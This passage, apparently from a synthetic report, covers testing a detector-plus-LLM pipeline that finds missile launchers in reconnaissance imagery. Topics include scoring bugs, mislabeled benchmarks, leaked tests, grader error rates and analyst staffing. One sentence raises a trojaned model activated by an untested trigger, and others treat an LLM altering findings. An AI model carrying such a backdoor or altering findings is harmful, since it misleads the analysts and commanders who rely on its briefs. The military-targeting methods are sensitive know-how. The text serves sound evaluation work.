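| The LLM omits or alters 4 or more of 100 confirmed findings | Analysts write the brief |
| A new version misses a launcher on the must-find list | The unit keeps the old version |

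The LLM would omit or alter four or more findings in about 2% of checks at the permitted error rate of 1%, and in about 96% of checks at an error rate of 8%.

The unit can withdraw either the detector or the LLM and keep the other. If the LLM fails, analysts can work from the detector's list. If the detector fails in snow, the unit can still use it on images of places without snow. An officer who is not responsible for the programme's schedule should decide what to withdraw.

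The unit can withdraw the detector only if it still has analysts who can search the images themselves. At five minutes an image, searching 10,000 images a week takes 833 hours, or about 21 full-time analysts. If the unit has kept only five, they can search about 2,400 images a week. They should start with the most important areas, and the brief should name the areas nobody has searched.

### How the test itself can fail

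All these decisions depend on scores, which can be wrong. Suppose the detector crashes on 20 of 100 images that each show a launcher, and finds the launcher in 60 of the other 80. If the scoring code skips images without a result, it will report a recall of 75% when the true figure is 60%. Testers can look for such faults by first scoring made-up outputs for which they know the correct score. For these 100 images, a list of every launcher should score 100%, an empty list should score 0%, and a list with 60 launchers and 20 missing results should score 60%.

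Faulty code can run for a long time while its results seem correct. Bajaj describes a one-line error in a widely used program for training LLMs that corrupted the training calculation, though the usual progress curves looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

The labels used to score the detector can also be wrong. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines (2026)* re-examined detections that a benchmark of labelled photographs had scored as failures. One annotator judged 66% of them to be valid, and another 77%. In many cases, the detector had found an object that nobody had labelled. If this happened with launchers, developers might train the detector to ignore real ones. Testers should therefore have people examine a sample of apparent errors before anyone tries to correct them.

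People, like models, can score higher when test answers leak. American airport officials had local staff test screeners covertly, and in 2015 a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports. GAO reports that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and that officials suspected the earlier tests had not stayed secret. Some airports had struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. Analysts who check rejected images should likewise not know how the detector scored them.

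An LLM used as an automated grader can flag correct claims as well as miss faulty ones. If the true share of faulty claims is t, and the grader flags a share s of faulty claims and a share f of correct ones, the share it flags altogether is

s × t + f × (1 − t)

If 4% of claims are faulty, a grader that flags 80% of faulty claims and 5% of correct ones will flag 8% of all claims, twice the true faulty share. Testers can correct for this if they know both of the grader's rates, but small errors in those rates matter. If they believe the grader flags 4% of correct claims when it really flags 5%, they will calculate a faulty share of 5.3% instead of 4%. People should recheck a sample of verdicts whenever the grader or its instructions change, because otherwise an update to the grader can look like a change in the LLM.

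### Costs and remaining gaps

Opening 1,000 rejected images a week at five minutes each takes 83 hours. Preparing 50 seeded images at half an hour each takes 25 hours, and checking 100 findings in the briefs takes about three. The total is 111 hours a week, or nearly three full-time analysts. Searching every image without a detector would take 21 analysts. Once seeded images have proved reliable, the unit could open fewer rejected images, but it should not stop altogether, because only real images can contain a type of launcher that nobody thought to seed.

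The hidden trial adds less work than it seems to, since analysts are already searching the images. Collecting real test images probably takes the most resources. Measuring recall in 12 conditions takes nearly 3,500 independent examples, more than one unit can collect. Several services could share the photography and the results, with each testing only the conditions the others lack.

Some errors would still get through. An LLM that reverses one finding in 1,000 would probably pass a test with 300 trials. At 75 findings a week, it would make such an error about once every 13 weeks. A trojan could be activated by a trigger that no test contained, and an enemy could introduce a new net the day after the latest seeded photographs. A commander might also use the brief to choose targets, even though the unit had tested it only for choosing which sites to photograph.

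None of the unit's figures would include the 40 launchers in garages. These launchers aren't visible in the images, so neither the detector nor the analysts can find them, even by auditing rejected images. The seeded launchers can't be used to estimate how many are missed this way, because they all stand where a camera can photograph them. The unit could learn about the hidden launchers only from other evidence, such as intercepted calls or an informant who has been inside the garages.
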